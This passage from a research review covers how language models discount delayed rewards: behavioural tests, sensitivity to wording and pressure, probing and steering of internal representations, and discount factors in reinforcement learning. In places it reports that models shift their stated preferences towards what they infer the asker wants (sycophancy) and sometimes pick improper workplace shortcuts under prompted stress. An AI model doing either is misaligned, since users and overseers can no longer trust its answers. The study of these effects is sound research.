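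Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational ones about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus usually answered four of the six preference questions as people do, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on five of the six and usually answered all ten belief questions correctly. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, though they did not test this. Telling a model to think as a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational.

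This agrees with the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported but supports it only weakly. At least four of the six preference questions are about risk, so the totals are a poor measure of time preference. Where a question needed two scenarios, Bini and colleagues also put both into one prompt and asked the model to treat them as separate. With both halves of a reversal test in one prompt, a model can detect the inconsistency and avoid it, or identify the experiment and reproduce the usual result.

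### The size, sign and description of a payment

Besides the magnitude effect, *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found that models share other human departures from a fixed discount function. These include the sign effect, which is discounting losses less than gains, and the hidden-zero effect, which is becoming more patient when an offer spells out that, for example, someone who takes 100 dollars today gets nothing next month.

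A fixed cost of waiting may explain the magnitude effect in people. It could also produce that effect in models, along with the sign effect and the high one-month rates in EconEvals. Over one month, a chooser who wants 56 cents for any wait and discounts at 6 per cent a year has an annual rate of about 50 per cent for a payment of 15 dollars but less than 7 per cent for one of 1,000 dollars. If waiting to pay a bill is as much trouble as waiting to be paid, the same chooser would rather pay 100 dollars now than in a month. The hidden-zero effect needs another explanation, because mentioning a zero changes neither the payments nor the trouble of waiting.

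The models did not show the decimal effect, in which people discount less when the amounts include odd cents, such as $25.12 instead of $25. The paper cites this and the models' exponential discounting as evidence that models do more than repeat published findings from their training data. The missing decimal effect is weak evidence, since few texts mention the effect. The absence of hyperbolic discounting is stronger evidence, because hyperbolic discounting is one of the most widely discussed results in the field. A model that only imitated the literature would be expected to reproduce it, as GPT-4o may have done when Mazeika and colleagues tested it.

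### How much evidence there is for present bias

Several experiments have measured the shape of models' discount curves, with conflicting results. Malberg and colleagues found modest shifts towards preference reversal, but in models that are now old. There is even less evidence for present bias. A preference reversal does not establish it, because a hyperbolic discounter with no special attachment to the present would also reverse.

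The high one-month rates in EconEvals could be a sign of present bias, but if so, it is slight. GPT-4o's rates imply a β of about 0.994 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's about 0.987, whereas Laibson drew his example curve with 0.6. A chooser with GPT-4o's values would reverse its preference only if the later payment were between about $100.50 and $101.06. In that range, it would take $100 now rather than wait a month for the larger payment, but would wait the extra month if both payments were a year further away.

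These figures apply to models choosing for a user, and a model speaking for itself might show a stronger bias. They also can't distinguish present bias from a fixed cost of waiting, because Fish and colleagues always offered 100 dollars as the immediate payment. Repeating the one-month questions with 1,000 dollars would separate the two. GPT-4o's rate would stay near 12.7 per cent under present bias, which reduces any delayed sum by the same proportion, but would fall to about 6.7 per cent under a fixed cost of 56 cents, which is tiny relative to 1,000 dollars.

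## How far wording, role and conversation change the result

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's measured discount rate almost as much as switching from the most patient model in a study to the least patient. Other additions, such as the user's name, barely change the rate. Knowing which additions matter helps show whether a test measures a lasting tendency of the model, its prediction of how a person would answer, or its prediction of what the user wants.

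### Pressure in new and continuing conversations

Ozer and Nti used the 27-item Kirby questionnaire to test the effect of pressure on seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model completed the questionnaire 30 times in each of five conditions. With nothing added to the prompt, all seven were patient, with a median k between 0.0003 and 0.006 per day.

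In one condition, the model read that it had failed at a task several times, had been criticized each time and was frustrated. The prompt did not mention pressure. Two other conditions took place in a single conversation. The model first completed the plain questionnaire, then was told to think that it was under pressure and asked for "your honest responses for the same questions".

| Condition | Compared with | Rise in k | 95 per cent confidence interval |
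|---|---|---|---|
| Failure and criticism, new conversation | Plain questionnaire, new conversation | 1.4-fold | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Pressure sentence, new conversation | Plain questionnaire, new conversation | 2.8-fold | 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Pressure sentence, same conversation | The model's first answers | 12.6-fold | 9.7 to 16.6 |
| Pressure sentence, same conversation | Pressure sentence, new conversation | 4.5-fold | 3.5 to 5.7 |

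A model with a k of 0.0016 values 100 dollars in 30 days at about 95 dollars today. If k rises 2.8-fold, the value falls to 88 dollars, and if k rises 12.6-fold, it falls to 62. The heroin users in the 1999 study had a k about twice that of the controls. The pressure sentence raised k by a larger factor than this, even in a new conversation.

In new conversations, the pressure sentence raised k 2.8-fold on average. It had no effect on GPT-5.6, Kimi or Claude Sonnet, so the average rise in the other four models must have been about sixfold. The sentence therefore changes the differences between models as well as their overall patience. When the sentence came as a follow-up, k rose in 87 per cent of the 209 conversations and fell in only three.

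Ozer and Nti conclude that models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. The models' first answers in the conversation matched those in the separate baseline condition, so the conversation itself had not made them less patient. Their answers changed at the follow-up, when their earlier answers were in the context and the request for "honest" answers may have implied that something was wrong with the earlier ones. Ozer and Nti link this to research on sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to shift their answers towards what they infer the user wants.

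In a pilot study, Ozer and Nti gave the questionnaire to several chat services, then sent the pressure sentence. All 55 answers that changed went from the later payment to the immediate one. A Qwen model that had first chosen to wait on all 27 items switched to the immediate payment on 21 of them. A consistent chooser who waits on only six items, as the model then did, has a k of about 0.064, 400 times the lowest possible score. But each service answered only once, so the pilot can't show how typical this is.

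The main experiment also has no condition that repeats the questionnaire without mentioning pressure, so it can't show how much of the 12.6-fold rise comes from repetition alone. In a new conversation, the phrase "the same questions" has no earlier questions to refer to, and this awkward wording may explain part of the difference between the two settings.

Still, a new conversation is a poor model of how an agent works. If an agent proposes a six-hour repair and is then asked to reconsider because time is short, its situation is much closer to the follow-up condition. A discount rate measured with a single question in a new conversation may greatly overstate how patient the agent will be at that point.

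### Why a name has so little effect

In EconEvals, Fish and colleagues added the user's name to the prompt, a detail that should not matter. They used 36 names, half of them stereotypically white and half stereotypically African-American, with nine women's and nine men's names in each half. Six models made the choices at a single delay. Differences between models accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variance in the estimated interest rates. The name accounted for 0.3 per cent, which is no more than chance could produce.

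The 97.9 per cent depends partly on which models Fish and colleagues included. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a much higher discount rate than the other five, and it accounts for about four-fifths of the variance between the six in the main EconEvals test. If a more typical model had replaced it, the name's share of the variance would probably have been larger, but its absolute effect would still be small. If the six models' rates were as far apart as in the main test, 0.3 per cent of the variance means a typical shift of less than half a percentage point in the annual rate.

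This result is compatible with the effect of pressure, because a name gives almost no information about the user's patience, whereas a sentence about pressure suggests that the user expects hurried answers. EconEvals contains the same contrast. When Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate the user wanted, nearly all of them chose correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. How closely a model follows an added sentence can thus depend on whether the sentence is relevant to the choice.

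The one exception to the name result fits this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro Preview applied different rates for men's and women's names, in the same direction as the gender difference in the Global Preference Survey, a large international survey of people. Names hint at gender, and this model seems to have used that information.

The two studies also differ in other ways that could affect their results. The models in EconEvals chose for a user, while Ozer and Nti's models answered for themselves, and neither study tested the other's addition. A model choosing for a user could reasonably disregard pressure on itself, since the user is the one who waits for the money. Adding the pressure sentence to EconEvals would show whether a model is less affected by it when choosing for someone else.

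Smaller models may also be less stable under irrelevant changes than the six in the name test. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model partly because its preferences stayed stable under small changes to the prompt, whereas those of similar-sized models shifted.

### Roles and instructions about the future

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (September 2025) proposes a measure of how far a prompt can change a model's patience. The researchers told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and then gave them the list of choices about 20 cents. They define a model's manipulability as the difference between its average discount weights under the two instructions. The list can only measure weights from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference is 0.33.

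Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before they answer, came close to the maximum. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, even discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. The prompt allowed only a single number as the answer, so models that do not reason beforehand may have had no chance to work out which number meant patience.

Low manipulability therefore does not show that a model has a firm time preference. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma score low because they gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model score low because their answers varied so widely that the researchers compare them to random number generators. A model could also become much more patient and still have a manipulability of zero, because the list can't distinguish an annual discount rate of 80 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

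The two responsive models also changed their choices with the role they played. They were more patient when told to act as a finance minister or an AI assistant, and less patient when told to imagine living through a national disaster. But the disaster prompt described scarce resources and an uncertain future, which are good reasons to want money soon even for someone with no pure time preference. The models could have been responding to those facts without any change in how they weigh time itself.

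Telling a model that it was a human living in Iran, the USA or Europe made no difference to any of the 12. In He and colleagues' study, by contrast, the value that models put on an hour of a user's time varied widely with the user's country. Incomes differ between countries and directly affect what an hour is worth, but there is less reason to expect the willingness to wait three weeks for a few cents to vary by country. However, Goli and Singh found that GPT-4's patience varied with the language of the question and was slightly greater in languages that can describe the future in the present tense.

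### Induced emotions

Sadness tends to make people more impatient about money, an effect psychologists call "myopic misery". *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) tested whether the same happens in language models. It induced sadness either by prompting the models to pretend to feel sad or by directly altering their internal activity. Neither method consistently changed the models' choices between earlier and later payments.

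Most of the models had no sensible discount curve to begin with, so this result doesn't show that their time preferences are unaffected by emotion. The fitted choices of the main model, Qwen3-4B, implied that it required less compensation for a longer delay. An experiment can't establish that sadness makes a model more impatient if the model doesn't normally discount delayed rewards. Only the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 clearly showed the expected pattern of requiring larger premiums for longer delays.

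The prompts did change choices about risk, where the models' usual behaviour was more orderly. With no emotion in the prompt, Qwen3-4B usually took a gamble when its average payoff exceeded the certain alternative. When the prompt told it to express even mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. Fear also makes people more cautious, but they still respond to the size of the prize.

The model's written reasoning suggests why the effect was so extreme. Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and saving either three or five, so the second option was better whatever happened. It wrote that the second option would save more lives on average, but also that the user had asked it to pretend to be afraid, and it chose to save one. When it had to choose between 20 and 30 dollars with no emotion assigned, it wrote about whether the user expected it to choose the larger sum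 or was testing whether an AI would admit to having no preferences. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces an answer, and neither example involves a delay, but in both the model treated a question about its preferences as a question about what the user wanted.

### How stable people's discount rates are

People's discount rates also change, so a model's rate need not be perfectly fixed to count as a preference. Psychologists often treat discounting as a trait because a person's k stays fairly stable over a year, according to research that Ozer and Nti cite. But a person's choices can also depend on the situation. In a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two, children waited longer if they had reason to trust the experimenter's promise.

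*Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wiegand and two colleagues recruited students from introductory economics courses for seven surveys over 12 weeks. Of these students, 153 completed the first survey. In each survey, students chose between lottery tickets for an earlier or a later draw, with a 300-dollar prize. Because the same choices came up repeatedly, such as a draw now against one in eight weeks, the researchers could see whether a student's answer changed merely because time had passed.

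The students became less patient over the 12 weeks because individual students' choices changed, not because patient students dropped out. For 63 per cent of the students, the best-fitting discount function was one that changed over time. Changes in the discount function also accounted for 72 per cent of the inconsistency between what students chose in advance and what they chose when the date arrived. Wiegand warns against extrapolating the decline in patience to longer periods, because it may reflect temporary circumstances or the effect of repeatedly answering the same questions.

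These findings may be consistent with the evidence for a stable trait. If everyone becomes somewhat less patient, the most patient person in January can still be the most patient in March. A correlation between two measurements reflects this stable ranking but not the overall shift, which Wiegand's experiment detects. Similarly, the name test shows that differences between models persist after an irrelevant change to the prompt, but not how far a relevant change could shift all the models.

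If a developer leaves a model unchanged, its discount rate should not drift from one new conversation to the next, but it can rise more than tenfold between two consecutive messages. It is unclear whether this is unusual by human standards, because Ozer and Nti did not give people the same follow-up. Some people would probably change their answers too, since human participants also try to guess what an experimenter is looking for.

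### Three views of what the tests measure

These results fit three explanations of a measured discount rate. The rate could reflect a disposition, a tendency of the model that persists across prompts. The model could instead be simulating a person, typical or specified, and giving that person's answer. Or it could be inferring what answer the asker wants. More than one explanation can apply. For example, a model might have a default rate that it drops as soon as the prompt suggests another.

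The best evidence for a disposition comes from EconEvals. Most of the models applied a fairly consistent interest rate across thousands of separate questions, and the differences between six of them persisted across 36 names. The three models that did not respond to pressure in a new conversation add some support. However, changing a name gives a model little reason to change its answer. A disposition strong enough to predict an agent's behaviour would have to persist under changes that suggest a different answer, and the follow-up result shows that for most of Ozer and Nti's models it did not.

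The best explanation for why roles matter is that the models simulate the character they are given. A finance minister should be more patient than a disaster victim, and the two responsive models followed that pattern. Ozer and Nti found a similar effect in separate dilemmas about cutting corners at work. The models chose the improper shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas when answering as themselves, but in 64 of 700 when told to assume human impulses such as stress and frustration. DeepSeek and Qwen made nearly all of those 64 choices.

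Simulation explains the models' ordinary answers less well. Without a role, Ozer and Nti's models were all more patient than the human controls in the 1999 study, so they were not reproducing that group's answers. The pressure experiment is also hard to explain as simulation. A history of failure, criticism and frustration should affect a model that is imitating a stressed person, but most of that scenario's apparent effect disappeared once Ozer and Nti removed runs in which a model had given the same letter to every question. Explicitly mentioning pressure had a much larger effect, though Ozer and Nti report no similar check for it.

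The view that models infer what the asker wants explains this difference, because the pressure sentence hints at the wanted answer more clearly than the story of failure does. It also explains why the same sentence had 4.5 times the effect after the model had already answered, and why Qwen3-4B's reasoning repeatedly referred to what the user expected. This view accounts for the largest changes better than the other two do, but it explains little about why models differ in patience when the prompt contains no hint, or why GPT-5.6, Kimi and Claude Sonnet ignored the pressure sentence in a new conversation.

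A few additions to Ozer and Nti's experiment would help distinguish the three accounts. The table shows what each account predicts if it is the main explanation.

| Change to the test | Disposition | Simulation of a person | Inference about the asker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the questions in the same conversation without mentioning pressure | Same answers | Much the same answers, as a person would give | Different answers |
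| Mention pressure, but say that the researchers expect the answers to stay the same | Same answers | Less patient answers | Same answers |
| Ask the model separately how a typical person would answer | Prediction can differ from its own answers | Prediction matches its own answers | No firm prediction |

The second test is the most informative about pressure, because the situation and the asker's apparent wishes favor different answers. Models that still became much less patient would probably be imitating a person under pressure. If the effect vanished, the earlier shifts would be better explained by models giving the answer the asker seemed to want. The first test is also needed to show how much a model changes its answers merely because someone asks again.

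## Where time preference is represented inside a model

A model's answers alone can't easily show whether it has a time preference of its own or is adjusting to what the prompt seems to ask for, so some researchers have examined the model's internal computations. If they found an internal signal that tracked the timing of payoffs across many prompts, and altering it changed the model's choices, that would be evidence of a lasting time preference.

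The most detailed study is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, which also reported the Kirby scores for Claude and Gemini. It examines Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers without writing out its reasoning first.

### The tools

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In this model, the list has 2,560 numbers and passes through 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the list.

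A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as short-term and long-term plans. If it then classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the labels, but the model may not use it. One way to check, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to remove the direction the probe found and see whether the model's performance changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness. Altering the internal features that best matched the probe's weights flipped the model's behaviour 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 17.6 per cent for features chosen partly for how active they were.

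Activation patching directly tests whether a component affects the answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, then copy the component's activations from one run into the other. Suppose the model favours the earlier payment by 4 points on the first prompt and the later payment by 4 points on the second. If copying the activations from the first run into the second reduces the later payment's lead to 2 points, the patch has closed a quarter of the 8-point difference between the runs.

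Attribution estimates the same effect from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would change the answer. It can scan a whole model quickly, but the result is approximate.

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to a model's activations while it answers. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made such vectors by averaging the difference in activations between examples of a behaviour and examples of its opposite. One behaviour was "myopic reward", a preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of the short-sighted answer was 0.49 without steering, 0.66 with the vector added and 0.44 with it subtracted. Instructing the model to be short-sighted raised the probability more, to 0.81.

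### Which layers affect the choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used two main kinds of prompt. Planning prompts offer a choice between a short-term and a long-term course of action, such as whether an organisation should focus on "firefighting and troubleshooting" or "culture-building and capability development". Investment prompts offer, for example, 20,000 dollars in 6 months or 500,000 dollars in 10 years. Many also state a time horizon, for example by asking for the option with the greatest benefit over 8 months.

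| Method | Prompts | Where the signal was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Planning | Above 95 per cent accuracy from about layer 17, with a peak of 99.2 per cent at layer 26 |
| Attribution | Planning | Attention around layer 24, MLPs in layers 31 to 35 |
| Attribution | Investment | Attention in layers 20 to 24, MLP in layer 31 |
| Activation patching | Investment | Attention in layers 24 and 21, MLPs in layers 35 and 31 |

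All four methods point to layers 17 to 35, but that is more than half of the model. The patching experiment is more informative because it found the largest effect in one place, the attention component of layer 24. Replacing that component's output removed an average of about 56 per cent of the difference between the two choices. Restoring its output alone recovered much less, which suggests that other components carry overlapping information.

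Layer 24 may not be specific to time preference. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model whether goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef were short-term or long-term. Attention in layer 24 again had the largest effect, although the question involves no preference. This attention component might represent time horizons in general, or it might help the model choose between any two answers.

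The patching experiment also mostly tested how the model responds to a stated horizon, since both prompts stated one in 57 of the 71 pairs. Someone who takes the six-month investment because they need the money within eight months is responding to a deadline, not being impatient. In only ten pairs, neither prompt stated a horizon, so the choice depended more on the model's own time preference. In those pairs, the effect came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22, and the MLPs contributed little.

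The probe's accuracy of 99.2 per cent, about one mistake in 120 test examples, is also weaker evidence of a preference than it seems. The researchers gave the model one option at a time and trained the probe to classify it as short-term or long-term, so the probe detects what kind of plan the model is reading, not which plan it would choose. A model that was indifferent to delay could produce the same result. The probe was already about 80 per cent accurate at layer 0, so much of the distinction can be detected from the choice of words. But the probe learned more than a few telltale phrases. The planning prompts used for training did not explicitly mention time, yet the probe was still more than 95 per cent accurate on options that did, such as "this quarter" and "20 years".

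Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In all nine, attention had its largest effect 60 to 70 per cent of the way through the layers. But restoring the best single attention component recovered about 90 per cent of the difference in the smallest models and only 18 to 30 per cent in those with 4 billion parameters or more. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable because some of them may have barely distinguished the two prompts. If the trend is real, larger models spread the decision over more components, and monitoring only one would not be enough.

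### From a time horizon to a choice

To see how the model represents time horizons, the researchers recorded its activations on 4,588 investment prompts. Some prompts stated no horizon, and the rest stated one between one second and five centuries. The researchers then plotted the activations in two or three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

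The horizons lay along a curve in order from seconds to centuries. But the direction of this order changed from token to token within the prompt, so short horizons were at one end at some tokens and at the opposite end at others.

The ordering became stable where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Four tokens mark this boundary: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". At the first token, the activations were ordered by horizon, but prompts that led to the earlier investment overlapped with those that led to the later one. By the word "assistant", the two groups had separated. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention turns the horizon into a two-way choice at this boundary, before the model begins its answer.

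The plots alone can't establish this. At the word "assistant", the two groups were already separate in the model's earliest layers, but the patching results suggest that the choice forms around layers 20 to 24. The early separation may reflect a feature of the prompt that predicts the choice, such as the order of the options, which strongly influenced this model in the paper's test of deadlines.

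### Steering towards the long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the direction found by the layer 26 probe and added it at different layers to steer the model. They scored the model by the log-probability of the long-term completion minus that of the short-term one. The average score rose from 0.17 without steering to 1.39 with a vector of strength 50 at layer 22. This increase multiplies the odds of the long-term completion over the short-term one by exp(1.22), or about 3.4. If a prompt had exactly these scores and only two possible answers, the probability of the long-term one would rise from 54 to 80 per cent.

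Steering also changed the model's longer answers. When asked what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge, the unsteered model recommended communication and trust. With long-term steering it emphasised resilience and shared purpose, and with short-term steering it emphasised immediate communication and deadlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers to 13 such questions, partly by looking for words about time, so the ratings may reflect vocabulary as well as advice. The text became incoherent at strength 60, close to the strength that produced the largest reported effect.

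None of this steering involved money, so it doesn't show a change in the model's discount rate. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) provides that evidence for Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model eight times as large. Shenk worked on both studies. Mráz and Shenk made a vector from short-term and long-term answers to 400 planning questions, then asked the model whether a user should take a sum now or a larger one between one hour and ten years later. The table shows the results of steering at layer 40. The middle column shows how many times larger the later payment had to be before the model would recommend waiting, averaged over all the delays.

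| Steering | Multiple needed to wait | Answers recommending the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 8.34 | 36 per cent |
| None | 2.67 | 55 per cent |
| Long-term | 1.12 | 80 per cent |

The difference was greatest at ten years. With short-term steering, the model recommended the immediate payment even when the later one was 100 times as large, which implies a discount rate of at least 46 per cent a year. With long-term steering, it recommended waiting for a payment less than 1.8 times as large, which implies a rate below 6 per cent. Random vectors of the same size had smaller effects, and the direction of these effects did not consistently match the sign of the steering.

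This is good evidence that an internal direction can change how a model discounts money, but weaker evidence that the direction represents the model's own time preference. The vector could instead make the model answer like a long-term planner, much as an instruction would, and Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with prompting.

### Why the best layer for a probe may be the wrong one to steer

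In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe worked best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At strength 20, steering raised the score by 0.51 at layer 22 and by 0.23 at layer 26. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model has largely finished computing the choice by layer 26, so the result is easy to detect there but the steering vector has few later calculations to influence.

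*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for emotions in models that process text, sound and images. In the main model, the probe worked best at the last layer, where steering had no more effect than a random vector. The paper reports that steering elsewhere was 26 times as effective, but that figure compares steering four layers together with steering the last layer alone. Steering only layer 18 was about seven times as effective as steering the last layer, and the effect at layer 18 was still not statistically distinguishable from zero.

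The layer where steering works best can come after the layer where probes work best. This was true of one of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, and of Qwen3-32B on planning questions, where probes worked best at layers 24 to 32 and steering worked best at layer 44. On the money questions, when Mráz and Shenk sampled several answers to each prompt, steering had its largest effect at layer 32 and its smallest at layer 44. The best steering layer therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

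A developer who can detect a preference still has to test separately whether, and where, it can be changed. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports an experiment with Google's Gemma on how earlier outcomes affect later choices. A probe could detect an economic variable in the model, but steering did not control the model's behaviour.

Steering that works on average can also fail on individual prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering is less reliable when the examples used to make the vector point in different directions. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction can be a poor approximation of how a model represents a behaviour. This may apply to time horizons, which models represent along a curve. The experiments on time all used single exchanges, so a vector that makes a model more patient in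 one answer may not have the same effect on an agent 40 steps into a task.

### What else steering could change

The layers that Rios-Sialer and colleagues identified represent more than time. In the same region, a probe could detect with about 95 per cent accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an earlier mistake. The directions for time and for mistakes were unrelated, so steering one might not change the other, but the researchers did not test this.

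Other qualities are harder to separate from patience. Mráz and Shenk note that their long-term answers also tended to be more abstract and preventive, and their short-term answers more urgent. Moderate long-term steering with their vector helped the model's travel itineraries pass more common-sense checks, while short-term steering made them pass fewer.

Attitude to risk may be the most important side effect. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen trained a probe on cautious and risk-seeking answers in several models and found a direction that predicted the models' choices between lotteries. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the models' discount rates, and steering towards caution raised them. In people, by contrast, those who are more cautious tend to be more patient. The same steering had only a weak effect on how the models shared money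 with others. Leng (2026), in a talk with the same title, described the direction as also governing time preference.

A shared representation is one explanation, but the models may instead treat a delayed payment as a risky one. Suppose a chooser thinks that 100 dollars promised for next month has a 70 per cent chance of arriving. A cautious chooser who values money by its square root would consider the promise worth a certain 49 dollars, and would rather have 50 dollars now. A risk-neutral chooser would value it at 70 dollars and wait. Steering the chooser from caution to neutrality would therefore make it look more patient without changing its time preference. Repeating the experiment with guaranteed payments would help separate the two explanations.

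Either way, a developer who tries to make an agent more patient could also make it more willing to gamble. An agent that became more willing to spend six hours on a permanent repair might also become more willing to try a repair that could destroy the data. Leng and Nguyen tested only how risk steering affects patience, so researchers would need to test the reverse by applying a patience vector while a model chooses between lotteries that pay out immediately. They could also derive the vector from a model's measured choices instead of from texts about the short and long term. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) did this for risk by finding the activations that best matched a model's choices between gambles.

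## What the discount factor in training does

A developer might try to make an agent more patient during training instead of steering it afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. The method already has a setting for how much later rewards count, called the discount factor γ (gamma). It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

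### The discounted return

An action's return is the weighted sum of the rewards that follow it. With r₀ for the reward at the current step, r₁ for the reward at the next and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

These are the weights of an exponential discounter, with γ in place of δ. If every step gave a reward of 1, the return would be 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, but most of the total weight falls within it.

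| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Weight of a reward 20 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.36 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 1 | No limit | 1 | 1 |

A step can be a single token or a turn, in which the agent acts and sees the result. A long answer contains thousands of tokens, so a γ of 0.99 discounts mildly when applied per turn but severely when applied per token.

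### Why most training does not discount

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor, γ, to 1. Discounting is necessary when a task never ends, because the undiscounted rewards could add up to infinity. A language model's attempt at a task, called an episode, ends when the model stops or reaches a limit, so the total stays finite without discounting. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes 1 as the typical value when the reward comes only at the end of an episode.

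Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, also effectively sets γ to 1. The model attempts a task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that this treats a whole attempt as one action. There are then no later steps to discount.

However, most proofs that such training converges on a good solution assume a γ below 1. These proofs use a measure of how often the agent visits each state, or situation, which is undefined without discounting because the agent could return to some states forever. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) rebuilds part of the theory with a measure that counts only visits to states the agent eventually leaves for good. Leaving out the other states doesn't change the total reward, since a state the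 agent keeps returning to must bring no reward if the total is finite.

They also describe two problems that discounting prevents. One is that a tiny change in an agent's behavior can make its expected total reward jump. Suppose an agent gets nothing while it stays where it is but loses 1 if it ever leaves. If it never leaves, its total is 0. If it has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving at each step, it will eventually leave, so its expected total is −1. With a γ of 0.95, the same chance would lower the expected total to only about −0.02. Training works by small adjustments, which give no guidance when the total can jump like this. Lee and Ryu prove that the total cannot jump as long as every action has some chance of being chosen, as every token does in a language model.

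In the second problem, an agent can collect a reward of 1 at any time and loses nothing by waiting. Without discounting, waiting and collecting always have the same value, so an agent that picks any action with the highest value may wait forever. Lattimore and Hutter's agent also never collected its payoff, but that was because its horizon kept moving forward. Methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as most language model training does, avoid the problem. Lee and Ryu's convergence proofs cover small problems with a separate set of probabilities for each state, so they do not guarantee the same result for a neural network.

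### Discounting as a penalty on length

If the only reward, R, comes at the end, an action taken n steps earlier has a return of γⁿ × R. When γ is 1, the return is R however long the attempt takes. When γ is below 1, a longer route to the same result has a lower return, so discounting penalizes length.

Developers sometimes want a model to finish in fewer steps. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With lower values of γ, the model used fewer guesses and approached the five or six needed when each guess halves the remaining range.

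On harder tasks, the same pressure can remove steps that the agent needs. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent uses tool calls to carry out requests, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and switching off the other alarms. ProCredit reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn, rewards the turn for any increase in the share passed, and adds a reward for completing the task. A turn's credit depends on its own reward and the discounted rewards of later turns.

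Ma and colleagues prove that, at a γ of 0.95, adding a turn that changes nothing cuts the value of all later rewards, as measured from any earlier turn, by 5 per cent. They call this a length tax. It depends only on the number of turns, so it is the same for reading a log before a risky edit as for making a pointless query.

In one of the paper's illustrations, two attempts pass the same three checks, one in 8 turns and the other in 16. With no discounting, the first turn of each attempt receives 1.5 in credit. With a γ of 0.95, it receives 1.11 in the shorter attempt and 0.79 in the longer one. The table shows results from training. Its last two columns cover only groups in which every attempt succeeded, and give the share of those groups in which the shortest attempt had the highest average credit.

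| Model size | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 | Shortest attempt ranked first, γ = 0.95 | Same attempts rescored, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 per cent | 71.5 per cent | 94.1 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
| 9 billion | 68.2 per cent | 78.2 per cent | 94.2 per cent | 6.3 per cent |
| 35 billion | 65.1 per cent | 78.7 per cent | 91.9 per cent | 15.5 per cent |

The models made eight attempts at each task, so the shortest would rank first by chance in about 12 per cent of groups. Discounting therefore made length, previously a minor influence, almost the only thing that distinguished successful attempts from one another. After training with a discount factor of 0.95, the two smaller models' attempts were 9 and 20 per cent shorter than with GRPO.

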